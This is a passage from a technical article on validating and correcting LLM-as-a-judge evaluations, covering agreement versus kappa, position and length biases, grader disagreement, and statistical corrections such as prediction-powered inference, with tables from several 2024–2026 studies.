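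Dorner and colleagues demonstrate this on MMLU with an artificial judge that gives the correct option 60% of the time and a random wrong option otherwise. With four options, a model that is 80% accurate would score only about 51% against this judge's answers, and one that is 90% accurate about 55%. The ranking of the models was still almost perfect. High agreement is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a correct ranking.

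*Judging the Judges* found much the same with real judges in 2024. It tested 11 language models and two string-matching rules as judges of nine candidate models' answers to 400 TriviaQA questions. The task was clear enough that individual human graders matched the human majority on 98.5% of answers. Even so, the best judges, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, gave some candidates scores up to five points away from the human scores.

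Some judges agreed with human graders on more than 90% of answers but gave scores that were off by more than ten points. These figures can't describe the same answers, because a score can't be off by more than the rate of disagreement. The agreement rates are presumably averages over several candidates, with lower agreement on the candidate whose score was furthest off. An evaluator who reports one agreement rate for all candidates can miss this, so it is better to calculate a separate rate for each.

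Two of the cruder graders ranked the candidates very well despite agreeing less with humans on individual answers. Mistral 7B and the rule that accepts any answer containing a listed one had Scott's pi values of only 0.66 and 0.64, compared with the high 0.80s for the best judges. But their rankings correlated with the human ranking at 0.98 and 0.99, as well as GPT-4 Turbo's did, because their biases were similar for every candidate. Gemma 2B, by contrast, scored some candidates far too high and others far too low. The candidates ranged from small Llama 2 models to GPT-4 Turbo, which probably made some of the ranking easy.

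A judge's error rates therefore need to be compared across the systems it grades, because they often differ. In the solar-cell study, Claude without an answer key passed far more of one system's wrong answers than of the others'. Error rates also differ when a judge favours its own model family. A judge that ranks a varied group of older models correctly may still misrank two strong models if one is from its own family.

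### Similar agreement, very different judges

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers on three sets of paired answers and collected about 541,000 verdicts. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons labeled with human preferences, JudgeBench has 350 pairs labeled for objective correctness, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. The table gives results for seven of the judges.

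| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench agreement | JudgeBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 96.4% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 95.6% | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 0.49 | 79.1% | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.47 | 66.4% | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.45 | 66.7% | 0.31 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.43 | 86.8% | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 78.8% | 0.38 | 69.6% | 0.37 |

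On MT-Bench, kappa was 34 to 41 points below raw agreement for every judge. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, but ties seem to account for about half of it. Their raw figure excludes pairs that people called a tie, while their kappa seems to include them, though they don't say whether it does. If kappa also excluded ties, and each of the two remaining verdicts was correct for about half the pairs, Claude's 84.8% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.70, but the reported value is 0.49.

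Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one third, which fits three verdicts. The raw agreement that would produce Claude's kappa is then

$$\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.489 \approx 0.66$$

This equals the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included. So counting ties lowers Claude's agreement by about 19 points, from 85% to 66%, and correcting for chance lowers it by another 17. The split between these two effects is approximate because chance agreement depends on how often each judge declares a tie.

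The 85% is therefore a reasonable measure of agreement on pairs where people preferred one answer, but it doesn't measure whether the judge recognizes that two answers are equally good. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the average gap between percent agreement and kappa was only about 10 points. With two equally common labels, kappa is $2p-1$ for an agreement rate of $p$, so the gap is $1-p$, the judge's error rate.

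Raw agreement rates on MT-Bench also differ little between judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are far more capable than the GPT-4 of 2023, yet all three agree with people about 85% of the time. Disagreement among the human voters probably limits the rate. If individuals pick the majority's favourite 89% of the time, a judge that always matched the majority would agree with individuals only 89% of the time.

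The same judges differ much more on JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B was within a point of Claude on MT-Bench, but on JudgeBench it chose the correct answer 66.4% of the time, compared with 95.6% for Claude and 50% for guessing. So agreement with people's preferences in chat is poor evidence that a judge can tell a correct answer from a wrong one. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited built-in reasoning where they could, so some of the weaker results might improve with it on.

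The ranking of the judges changed accordingly. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Eleven of the 21 judges moved at least four places between two of the test sets, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top four on all three. Some of the movement is noise, because judges next to each other in the MT-Bench ranking differ by less than 0.01 in kappa on average, about half the sampling error of a single judge's kappa. Llama's drop is not noise, since its agreement fell by almost 18 points.

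### Position and length

The early judges were very sensitive to the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then swapped the order of the two answers. GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in 24%. The test was unusually hard because the two answers were similar in quality.

Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs and also measured repeatability, with 17 of their judges. On average, swapping the order of the answers changed about 10% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench.

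| Judge | Repeatability, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swapping, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swapping, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.99 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.99 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.98 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.96 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.96 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.95 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
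| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.89 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, but its verdicts also changed most often when the answers were swapped. MiniMax M2.7 changed almost as many verdicts, but it was less repeatable, so some of those changes would have happened without the swap. Several judges that were fairly consistent on MT-Bench when the answers were swapped were much less so on JudgeBench, probably because they chose by position when they couldn't tell which answer was right. The two judges that did best on JudgeBench were slightly more consistent there than on MT-Bench.

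The audit also reports net position bias, which is how far one position's share of wins differs from half. It ranged from 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 points for Qwen 3 8B, with a median of 4.5. An inconsistent judge can still have a low net bias, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. MiniMax M2.7, for example, had a net bias of only 2 points.

The figure seems too high for some judges. Qwen picked one position 69% of the time. Without ties, it would have to change at least 38% of its verdicts when the answers swap places, but it changed 19%. Ties could explain the mismatch, since each tie lowers the share of wins for both positions. The share of changed verdicts is therefore the safer measure.

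Length seems to affect judges' verdicts less than it used to. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with reworded copies of their own lists. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 chose the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 chose it 9% of the time. In the 2026 audit, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges.

A correlation near zero doesn't quite show that the judges ignore length. If longer answers tend to be better, a fair judge should choose them more often, so it would be more useful to compare the judges' correlation with the one between length and human choices on the same pairs. Norman and colleagues also used only one prompt, and they warn that the result may not hold for other instructions or tasks.

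### Matching the average mark without ranking the answers

On graded work, a judge can also give marks close to people's without telling good work from bad. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark physics work that people had already marked: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1. The table shows the range of rank correlations between each judge's marks and the human ones.

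| Work | Material the judges received | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 771 university exam answers | No solution | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| 1,151 school and textbook answers | No solution | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| The same 1,151 answers | Official solution | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| 1,400 plots (three judges) | Scoring scale and notebook | 0.84 to 0.91 |
| 55 sets of five short essays | No marking guidance | −0.01 to 0.15 |
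| The same 55 sets | Guidance and five marked examples | −0.02 to 0.11 |

The judges ranked the structured answers well. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written those answers, and students' work might be harder to mark, so Yeadon and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound. They also counted extreme disagreements on the school and textbook questions, meaning cases where all five judges gave full marks and people gave zero, or the reverse. Without the solution, the judges over-credited 13 answers and under-credited nine, including one of 9.361 yards that they failed when the textbook's answer was 9.4. Giving them the solution improved agreement overall and cut extreme over-crediting to two cases, but under-crediting rose to 12.

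The essay results differ greatly depending on the measure. Five people gave every set of essays a mark out of 100, and the judges' average mark served as a committee mark.

| Instructions to the judges | Average mark | Committee's average distance from the human mean | Committee's rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 52.4 | 13.4 | 0.09 |
| Marking guidance | 53.6 | 12.9 | −0.04 |
| Guidance and five marked examples | 64.0 | 3.2 | 0.03 |

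The average human mark was 66.3. Giving the judges five marked examples brought their marks close to this average, but they still ranked the essays no better than chance. The examples apparently helped the judges match the general level of the human marks, but not identify which essays deserved higher marks.

A small average error was easy to achieve because the human marks were close together, with a standard deviation of about six, and averaging five markers' marks brings them closer still. If the marks were roughly normally distributed, giving every set 66 without reading it would produce an average error of about 2.3 marks, compared with the committee's 3.2.

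These judges would also pass the usual test of agreeing with people as well as people agree with each other. Two human markers differed by 6.8 marks on average, more than twice the committee's distance from the human mean. The rank correlation between two human markers was only 0.05, lower than the committee's 0.09 without guidance. The committee would pass because the human markers agreed so little, and this test is informative only when people agree well enough for their marks to be meaningful.

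For the same reason, the study can't show that models are unable to rank essays. The markers agreed so little on individual marks (an intraclass correlation of 0.035) that even a judge that knew the true quality of every set would have an expected correlation of only about 0.4 with the average of five human marks. This estimate is also consistent with the markers sharing no ranking at all, in which case no judge could have matched their marks better than chance. Testing whether models can rank essays would require essays that differ more in quality, or many more markers for each essay.

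### When qualified people disagree

Two graders can disagree because one made a mistake or because more than one verdict is reasonable. When a person's choice on MT-Bench differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's explanation. People called GPT-4's judgment reasonable in 75% of cases but were willing to change their own choice in only 34%. So in at least 41% of these disagreements, the person found GPT-4's verdict reasonable but still preferred their own.

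Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study how such cases affect the testing of judges. Evaluators usually have several people each pick one verdict per answer, then treat the most common verdict as the true label. Guerdan and colleagues call this forced choice and compare it with response sets, in which graders mark every verdict they consider reasonable.

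The question about Dame Edna's home in Australia shows why this matters. The key is "Moonee Ponds", and the answer to grade is "Melbourne". Suppose 30% of graders consider only "correct" reasonable, 20% consider only "incorrect" reasonable, and 50% would accept either. If graders who accept either verdict choose "correct" 80% of the time, the forced choices come out as

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0 & 0.8\\ 0 & 1 & 0.2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.3\\0.2\\0.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.7\\0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

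Suppose 30% of graders would accept only "correct" as the verdict on an answer, 20% would accept only "incorrect", and 50% would accept either. If the graders who accept either choose "correct" 80% of the time, the majority label is "correct", by 70% to 30%. If they choose it only 20% of the time, perhaps because the instructions sound stricter, the label becomes "incorrect", by 60% to 40%. In both cases, 80% of graders would accept "correct" and 70% would accept "incorrect", but a judge scored against the majority label gets no credit for choosing the other verdict.

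Guerdan and colleagues' full model adds a second matrix, $E$, for slips of attention. If $\theta$ is the distribution of response sets that careful graders would give and $F$ describes how graders choose when forced to pick one verdict, the observed verdicts are $O = F(E\theta)$. Many combinations of $\theta$, $E$ and $F$ produce the same $O$, so forced choices alone can't show whether a 70–30 split arose because graders firmly disagree, because most would accept either verdict, or because some were careless.

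This can lead an evaluator to choose the wrong judge. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxic language in online comments. The usual methods selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one the researchers selected after accounting for comments with several reasonable ratings. Their framework assumes that existing datasets record only the single rating each person was required to choose. Evaluators therefore have to infer which other ratings that person would have considered reasonable, and the size of the effect depends partly on how they do this. Toxicity is also more open to interpretation than most factual questions.

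Much of the disagreement over factual questions is about the grading rule, which the evaluator can settle in advance. If a city counts as specific enough under the rule, "Melbourne" is correct, and a grader who fails it has made a mistake. The single label then has a clear meaning, though one that depends on the rule. Relevance and informativeness are harder to settle this way, because people can read the same definition and still disagree about whether a partial answer addresses the question.

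When more than one verdict on an answer is reasonable, a majority label records only which one most graders chose when they had to pick. The formula for bias still works, but its "true score" is now the share of answers that most graders marked correct, and a change in the graders' instructions could move it even if the answers stayed the same. An evaluator can avoid some of this problem by adding a verdict such as "could be either", or by asking graders to list every verdict they would accept (a response set) for a sample of answers. The evaluator can then separately count the judge's verdicts that few graders would accept, which are much stronger evidence against the judge than a choice between two reasonable verdicts.

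## Correcting judge scores with human labels

A judge's score alone isn't enough to work out how far off it is. The judge in the first worked example passes 30% of wrong answers and fails 5% of correct ones, so it gives 82% to a candidate model whose true score is 80%. A judge that passes 40% of wrong answers and every correct one would give the same 82% to a candidate whose true score is 70%. More verdicts don't help, because both judges would still give 82%. People have to label some of the answers to tell the two cases apart. The correction methods treat these labels as true, so any labeling mistakes carry over into the corrected score.

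### Undoing the judge's errors

A judge with false acceptance rate $\alpha$ and false rejection rate $\beta$ gives a candidate with true score $t$ an expected score of

$$s=(1-\beta)\,t+\alpha\,(1-t)=\alpha+(1-\alpha-\beta)\,t$$

Solving for $t$ gives the error-rate correction:

$$t=\frac{s-\alpha}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

In the example, (0.82 − 0.30) / 0.65 = 0.80. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

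The denominator, called Youden's $J$, measures how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes both at the same rate. The judge also multiplies gaps between candidates by $J$, so when $J$ is 0.65, a true gap of 10 points appears as 6.5. This judge overstates true scores below about 86% and understates those above.

Dividing by $J$ restores the gap, but it also magnifies random error. Suppose people label 200 of the 1,000 answers, chosen at random, and find 160 correct and 40 wrong. The false acceptance rate then depends on only 40 answers. If $N$ is the number of unlabelled answers, and $n_c$ and $n_w$ are the numbers of labelled answers that are correct and wrong, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

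$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{s(1-s)}{N}+\frac{(1-t)^2\,\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n_w}+\frac{t^2\,\beta(1-\beta)}{n_c}\right]$$

In the example, this gives a 95% interval of ±7.3 points. The 200 human labels alone would give ±5.5. The corrected interval is wider because the correction uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and leaves out the share of labelled answers that were correct (80%). Even with unlimited judge verdicts, the corrected interval would be ±6.0.

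Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats human labels alone. If the judge's two error rates are equal, it does so only when both are below about 15% and the true score isn't too close to 0% or 100%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two replies, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

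Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 1,000 verdicts and 200 labels. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time, whatever that score was. Intervals calculated from the raw verdicts almost never contained it, except near the one score where the judge's two kinds of error cancel out. Raw intervals are narrow because they measure only how much the judge's score would vary with a different set of questions. If the judge in the running example grades 1,000 answers from a model with a true score of 60%, it reports about 69%, with a raw interval of 66% to 72%.

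### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, introduced in 2023, makes better use of the same labels. Its basic form averages the judge's verdicts on the unlabelled answers, then adds the average of human label minus verdict on the labelled ones. Suppose people mark 83% of the labelled answers correct, while the judge passes 84% of those answers and 82% of the unlabelled ones. The estimated share of correct answers is 82 + (83 − 84), or 81%.

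The method can also give the verdicts less weight. If $\bar y$ is the share of labelled answers that people marked correct, $s_L$ the judge's score on those answers and $s_U$ its score on the unlabelled ones, the estimate is

$$\hat t=\bar y+\lambda\,(s_U-s_L)$$

With a weight $\lambda$ of 1, the formula is the plain version, and with a weight of 0 it uses only the human labels. The bracket compares the judge's scores on the two sets of answers. The judge passed a larger share of the labelled answers than of the unlabelled ones, which suggests that the labelled sample was slightly better than the rest, so the formula lowers the human figure of 83%. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the judge is biased. A constant bias shifts $s_U$ and $s_L$ equally, so it cancels out.

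The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels. In the example it is about 0.56, because a full adjustment would add noise from the judge's errors. The table compares the methods by their 95% intervals and by the number of human labels needed to get the same precision without a judge.

| Method, with 200 labelled answers | 95% interval | Equivalent human labels |
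|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.5 points | 200 |
| Error-rate correction, 800 further verdicts | ±7.3 | 116 |
| Prediction-powered, full weight, 800 further verdicts | ±5.1 | 234 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight, 800 further verdicts | ±4.4 | 316 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight, unlimited verdicts | ±4.1 | 369 |

With the best weight and 800 further verdicts, each human label is as informative as about 1.58 labels used alone. With unlimited verdicts, the figure rises to about 1.85. This is a useful reduction in labeling, but close comparisons still require many labels. If the errors in the two scores were independent, an evaluator would need almost 1,700 labels for each model to measure the gap between two such models to within two points, even with unlimited verdicts.

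*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the order in the table holds generally for yes-or-no verdicts and large samples. The best-weighted version is as precise as maximum likelihood, which fits the true score and both error rates together. The plain version is less precise, and the error-rate correction is less precise still unless the judge is perfect.

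They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and each of three other models, with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They used 10% of the votes as human labels, or 41 to 49 per pair of models. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with the best weight and 76 to 96 points wide with the error-rate correction. A standard interval from the same votes alone would be about 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges' verdicts seem to have added nothing useful.

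That isn't surprising, because the judges were poor at predicting the votes, with $J$ between 0.14 and 0.46. In another test, *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 matched 68.3% of human preferences between chatbot replies. If its errors were balanced and each side won half the votes, combining 100 human votes with unlimited GPT-5.2 verdicts would give an estimate as precise as about 116 human votes alone.

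### Why the gain is limited

The value of a judge depends on the correlation $\rho$ between its verdicts and the true labels. For yes-or-no verdicts,

$$\rho^2=\frac{J^2\,t(1-t)}{s(1-s)}$$

which is about 0.46 in the example. The squared correlation is the share of the variation in the labels that the verdicts explain. Unlimited verdicts can remove the uncertainty from that share, but only human labels can reduce the rest. The labels are therefore worth at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times their number, or 1.85 times in the example. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better with randomly chosen labels if it starts out knowing nothing about the judge. Their proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates.

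They also prove a simpler limit for strong candidates. If the judge scores at least half of the answers correctly, but is correct no more often than the candidate, the gain is at most a factor of two.

If the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the candidate's answers, at least half of the answers the judge fails are correct. Assuming every answer is correct is right as often as the candidate is, so following the judge is no more accurate. The two methods differ only on the answers the judge fails, so at least half of those must be correct. For the model with a true score of 95%, the judge fails about 48 correct answers and 35 wrong ones out of 1,000, so 58% of the answers it fails are correct.

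Among answers with the same verdict, the yes-or-no label has variance $\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the share that are correct. Since $\mu$ is at least one half, this variance is at least $(1-\mu)/2$. Its average over both verdicts is therefore at least $(1-t)/2$, where $t$ is the share of all answers that are correct. The total variance is $t(1-t)$, which is at most $1-t$. The verdicts thus leave at least half of the variance unexplained, so $\rho^2$ is at most one half and the gain is at most two.

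The actual gain can be much smaller. For the 95% model it is 1.36. When the judge grades yes-or-no questions by comparing answers with its own, and the candidate gets right every question the judge gets right, the gain is never above 1.125. This is the case in which rankings reverse. For the 80% judge and the 95% candidate in the earlier ranking example, the gain is about 1.01.

A judge that often agrees with human labels may still not reduce the number of labels needed. For example, if a candidate model is right 95% of the time, a judge that ignores the answers and passes 95% of them at random has no bias and agrees with the truth on 90.5% of them. But its verdicts contain no information about which answers are right. An evaluator who already knew the bias was zero could use the judge's score as it is. Otherwise, measuring the bias takes as many labels as measuring the true score directly.

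Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible gain on real benchmarks. On MMLU, it stayed below a factor of two, often far below, except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The gain from GPT-4 was below two even when it judged the weaker Llama 3 70B. On MT-Bench, the gain from GPT-4's verdicts came close to two for some models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, the gain stayed below two even when the strongest model they considered judged the weakest.

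Using a judge's confidence instead of a yes-or-no verdict helped a little. When Llama 3.1 405B gave the probability that each MMLU answer was right, the gain rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B, which was about 5% less accurate than the judge. The gain stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5.

### Getting more from each label

The factor-of-two limit applies only when the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the candidate. If the judge makes half as many, the limit rises to four. In general, the limit rises in proportion to the ratio of the candidate's mistakes to the judge's. A judge can therefore save more labels when the candidate is weak, or when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

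A judge's verdicts can add much more to a set of labels when the judge has an answer key. The difference can be calculated from the error rates in Han and colleagues' solar-cell study. With unlimited verdicts from Claude Opus 5.5, each label would have been worth about 27 labels used alone when the model had the key, and about 1.45 when it had neither the key nor any retrieved material. In both cases, the true label records whether an answer matches the computed key, so the larger figure doesn't account for the work of finding errors in the key.

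Evaluators can also use the judge's verdicts to choose which answers people label. In the running example, they could draw 164 answers from those the judge passed and 36 from those it failed, in proportion to the size of each group. Weighting the human results by group size then gives an interval of ±4.4 points, the same as prediction-powered inference with the best weight. Sampling by verdict prevents the sample from having too many good or bad answers, while prediction-powered inference uses the verdicts to adjust for that imbalance afterwards.

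Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found the same overlap in real data. They divided answers into ten bands by automatic score and sampled each band in proportion to its size. Ordinary random sampling had 1.07 to 1.62 times the squared error of this method on three sets of human preferences, and about 1.5 to 3 times on AttributedQA, where people check whether cited evidence supports an answer. After this sampling, even the best linear correction reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%.

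More elaborate sampling can increase the error. Evaluators want to collect more labels where human verdicts vary most, but they have to predict where that is. When Liu and colleagues used the automatic scores to predict it, the change in squared error ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase across the 19 AttributedQA systems. For the system with the largest increase, almost all the scores in the top band were near 1, so the method cut that band's labels from 25 to five, even though people accepted only 77% of the answers in it.

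Using early labels to choose which answers to label next often worked better on AttributedQA, but the resulting 95% intervals contained the true score only 88% to 94% of the time. Most work on prediction-powered evaluation assumes that earlier results don't influence which answers people label next (*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, 2026), so evaluators who let them do so need different interval formulas.

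### When the labels come from somewhere else

If an evaluator already knew the judge's error rates exactly, the factor-of-two limit would disappear, because the error-rate correction could turn an unlimited supply of verdicts into an exact score. Evaluators may therefore be tempted to measure the error rates once and reuse them for every new candidate.

Labels for one model's answers can be reused to correct another model's score if the judge has the same error rates on both. Suppose an evaluator labels answers from the 80% model and then wants to score the 60% model, which the judge puts at 69%. The error-rate correction gives (0.69 − 0.30) / 0.65, or 60%. Prediction-powered inference would subtract the two-point bias measured on the first model and give 67%. Lee and colleagues prefer the error-rate correction because it doesn't require the labelled sample to have the same share of correct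 answers as the new one.

But error rates often differ between candidates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate in biology. The table shows Gemma's lead, in points, as estimated with two judges.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
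| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Correction with each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Prediction-powered, with each model's own labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The shared correction made the error much worse, and its 95% intervals excluded zero. This happened because, when both candidates have the same $\alpha$ and $J$, subtracting one corrected score from the other removes $\alpha$ and leaves the raw gap divided by $J$. For Mistral Large, $J$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers, so a raw gap of −12.7 became about −33. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign of the gap, so a correction with shared error rates can never reverse a wrong ranking.

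Mistral Large's $J$ was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, so it could barely distinguish the right ones from the wrong ones. Correcting the scores with the judge's error rates on each model's answers removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval, −64 to +53 points, was too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead by about ten points with Mistral Large as the judge and nine with Gemma 4 31B.

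Using one shared correction for two models isn't safe when their scores are close, even if the judge's error rates on them are similar. In mathematics, Gemma led by 0.3 points, and the differences in $J$ between the two models could have been due to chance. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. Prediction-powered estimates of the gap were within one point of zero. Fiedler recommends measuring $J$ separately for each candidate and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between them, rather than choosing a correction because it gives the preferred result.

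A strong candidate's answers are also a poor basis for estimating the judge's error rates when correcting a weak candidate's score, because so few of them are wrong. A random sample of 200 answers from the 95% model contains about ten wrong ones, of which the judge would be expected to pass three. If it passes two or four instead, the estimated false acceptance rate is 20% or 40%. The difference hardly matters for the 95% model, whose corrected score would be 95.7% or 94.1%. But for a model with a true score of 50%, the corrected score would be 57% or 41%.

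The judge's error rates can also differ between candidate models even when it behaves the same way on each question. Suppose the judge passes 10% of wrong answers to easy questions and 50% of wrong answers to hard ones. If a weak model's wrong answers are split evenly between the two, the false acceptance rate is 30%. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes on easy questions, so perhaps 80% of its wrong answers are to hard ones, and the rate rises to 42%. If the stronger model's true score is 90% and the evaluator corrects its score with the weak model's rate, the result is about 92%, and that two-point error is as large as the gap between many leading models.

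Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the judge's error rates separately for groups of answers, such as short and long ones, and then combining the corrected scores. The same approach could separate easy questions from hard ones, but each group needs enough labelled answers, both correct and incorrect. When people label a random sample of the candidate's own answers, variation in difficulty doesn't bias prediction-powered inference, because the sample contains the same mix of questions.

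### Putting bounds on the error rates

Evaluators can also estimate the judge's error rates within bounds, instead of treating them as known or estimating them freely. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) fits the true score and both error rates to all the labels and verdicts. It calculates the bounds from the labelled sample, using ranges that have a 75% chance of containing each rate. In the running example, where the judge passed 12 of 40 wrong answers and failed eight of 160 correct ones, the bounds would be about 23% to 39% for the false acceptance rate and about 4% to 8% for the false rejection rate.

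The bounds exclude extreme combinations that might fit a small sample by chance. This makes the estimate less variable but can introduce bias, since a true error rate may lie outside its bounds. On a set of toxic comments and a set of replies labelled for safety, the method reduced squared error by up to about 9% compared with prediction-powered inference. When Shen and colleagues also grouped the answers by the judge's confidence and set bounds for each group, the reduction reached about 23% on the first set and just over 30% on the second. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

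If the fixed bounds are wrong, the advantage eventually disappears, because more labels reduce the random error of every method but don't remove the bias from the bounds. Shen and colleagues reduce this risk by letting the bounds narrow as the sample grows, although their proofs cover only fixed error rates. When most answers are correct, as with strong candidates, mistakes about the false rejection rate shift the corrected score most. In the running example, a one-point error in that rate shifts the score four times as far as a one-point error in the false acceptance rate.

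### Biases that comparisons can't reveal

Some evaluators try to remove a judge's bias without human labels. In pairwise judging, for instance, they model each verdict as depending on the quality of the two answers and on the judge's preference for longer answers, then estimate both from the verdicts. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that the verdicts alone are not enough to separate quality from length preference.

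Let $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ be the quality of two answers, $x_a$ and $x_b$ their lengths, $c$ the judge's preference for length and $\kappa$ its preference for the first position. In the usual model, the log-odds that the judge picks $a$ when it comes first are

$$\theta_a-\theta_b+c\,(x_a-x_b)+\kappa$$

Adding $\delta x$ to the quality of every answer and subtracting $\delta$ from $c$ leaves every predicted verdict the same, because the changes cancel. If a judge usually prefers a long answer to a short one, the long answer may be better and the judge indifferent to length, or the two may be equally good and the judge biased. Both explanations fit any number of comparisons equally well. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts, where 26 times as many comparisons added no information about $c$.

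Statistical software still returns an answer, because the usual method includes a prior assumption that quality and length are unrelated. It therefore treats everything that length predicts as bias. This correction improves the ranking only if the assumption is roughly true. In simulations, it helped when the correlation between quality and length was low and did harm once the correlation passed a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the set-up. It improved results on LLMBar's misleading pairs and worsened them on two more ordinary datasets.

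Position bias doesn't have this problem, since evaluators can show the judge the same two answers in both orders. Xu and colleagues apply the same idea to length by presenting the same content in a short and a long version. Any difference in the verdicts must then come from the presentation, so evaluators can measure $c$ without human labels, but only if the longer version adds no content.

Evaluators who can't rewrite the answers need some trusted labels to check whether the correction brings the ranking closer to human judgment. With ten or more labels, Xu and colleagues' test never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 trials. Because the trials were not all independent, they estimate that the error rate could still be as high as 6%. The check is most useful for cheaper judges. On answers with known numbers of true and false statements, correcting for length raised the share of the best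 answers that five cheap judges found by 20 to 32 percentage points. It made no difference for the strongest models, which had little length bias to correct.

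## How to validate a judge

Evaluators need human labels both to correct a judge's scores and to show that the scores need no correction. Each benchmark needs its own validation study with its own labels, because a judge that does well on news summaries may do badly on legal questions. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2025) compared 11 models with human annotations on 20 datasets. Agreement varied with the property being judged, the annotators' expertise, and whether a person or a model had written the text.

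### From a grading rule to two error rates

Suppose an evaluator wants to rank five models on 1,000 short questions about history and geography, using a judge with an answer key. The evaluator first decides whether "correct" means that an answer matches the key or that it is true. If it means matching the key, labellers compare each answer with the key. If it means true, they look up the facts without seeing the key, because otherwise they would repeat any mistakes in it, and those would count as agreement with the judge.

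The grading rules should settle the hard cases before labelling starts, such as answers that are less specific than the key and responses that give two answers. A trial on 30 or 40 answers usually exposes gaps in the rules and faults in the judge's prompt. Those answers shouldn't count towards the final result, because a prompt adjusted to fit them will look better on them than on new ones.

The evaluator then draws answers at random from every candidate model and from both easy and hard questions. A sample from only one model can miss the judge's worst errors because error rates can differ greatly between systems, as they did in the solar-cell study.

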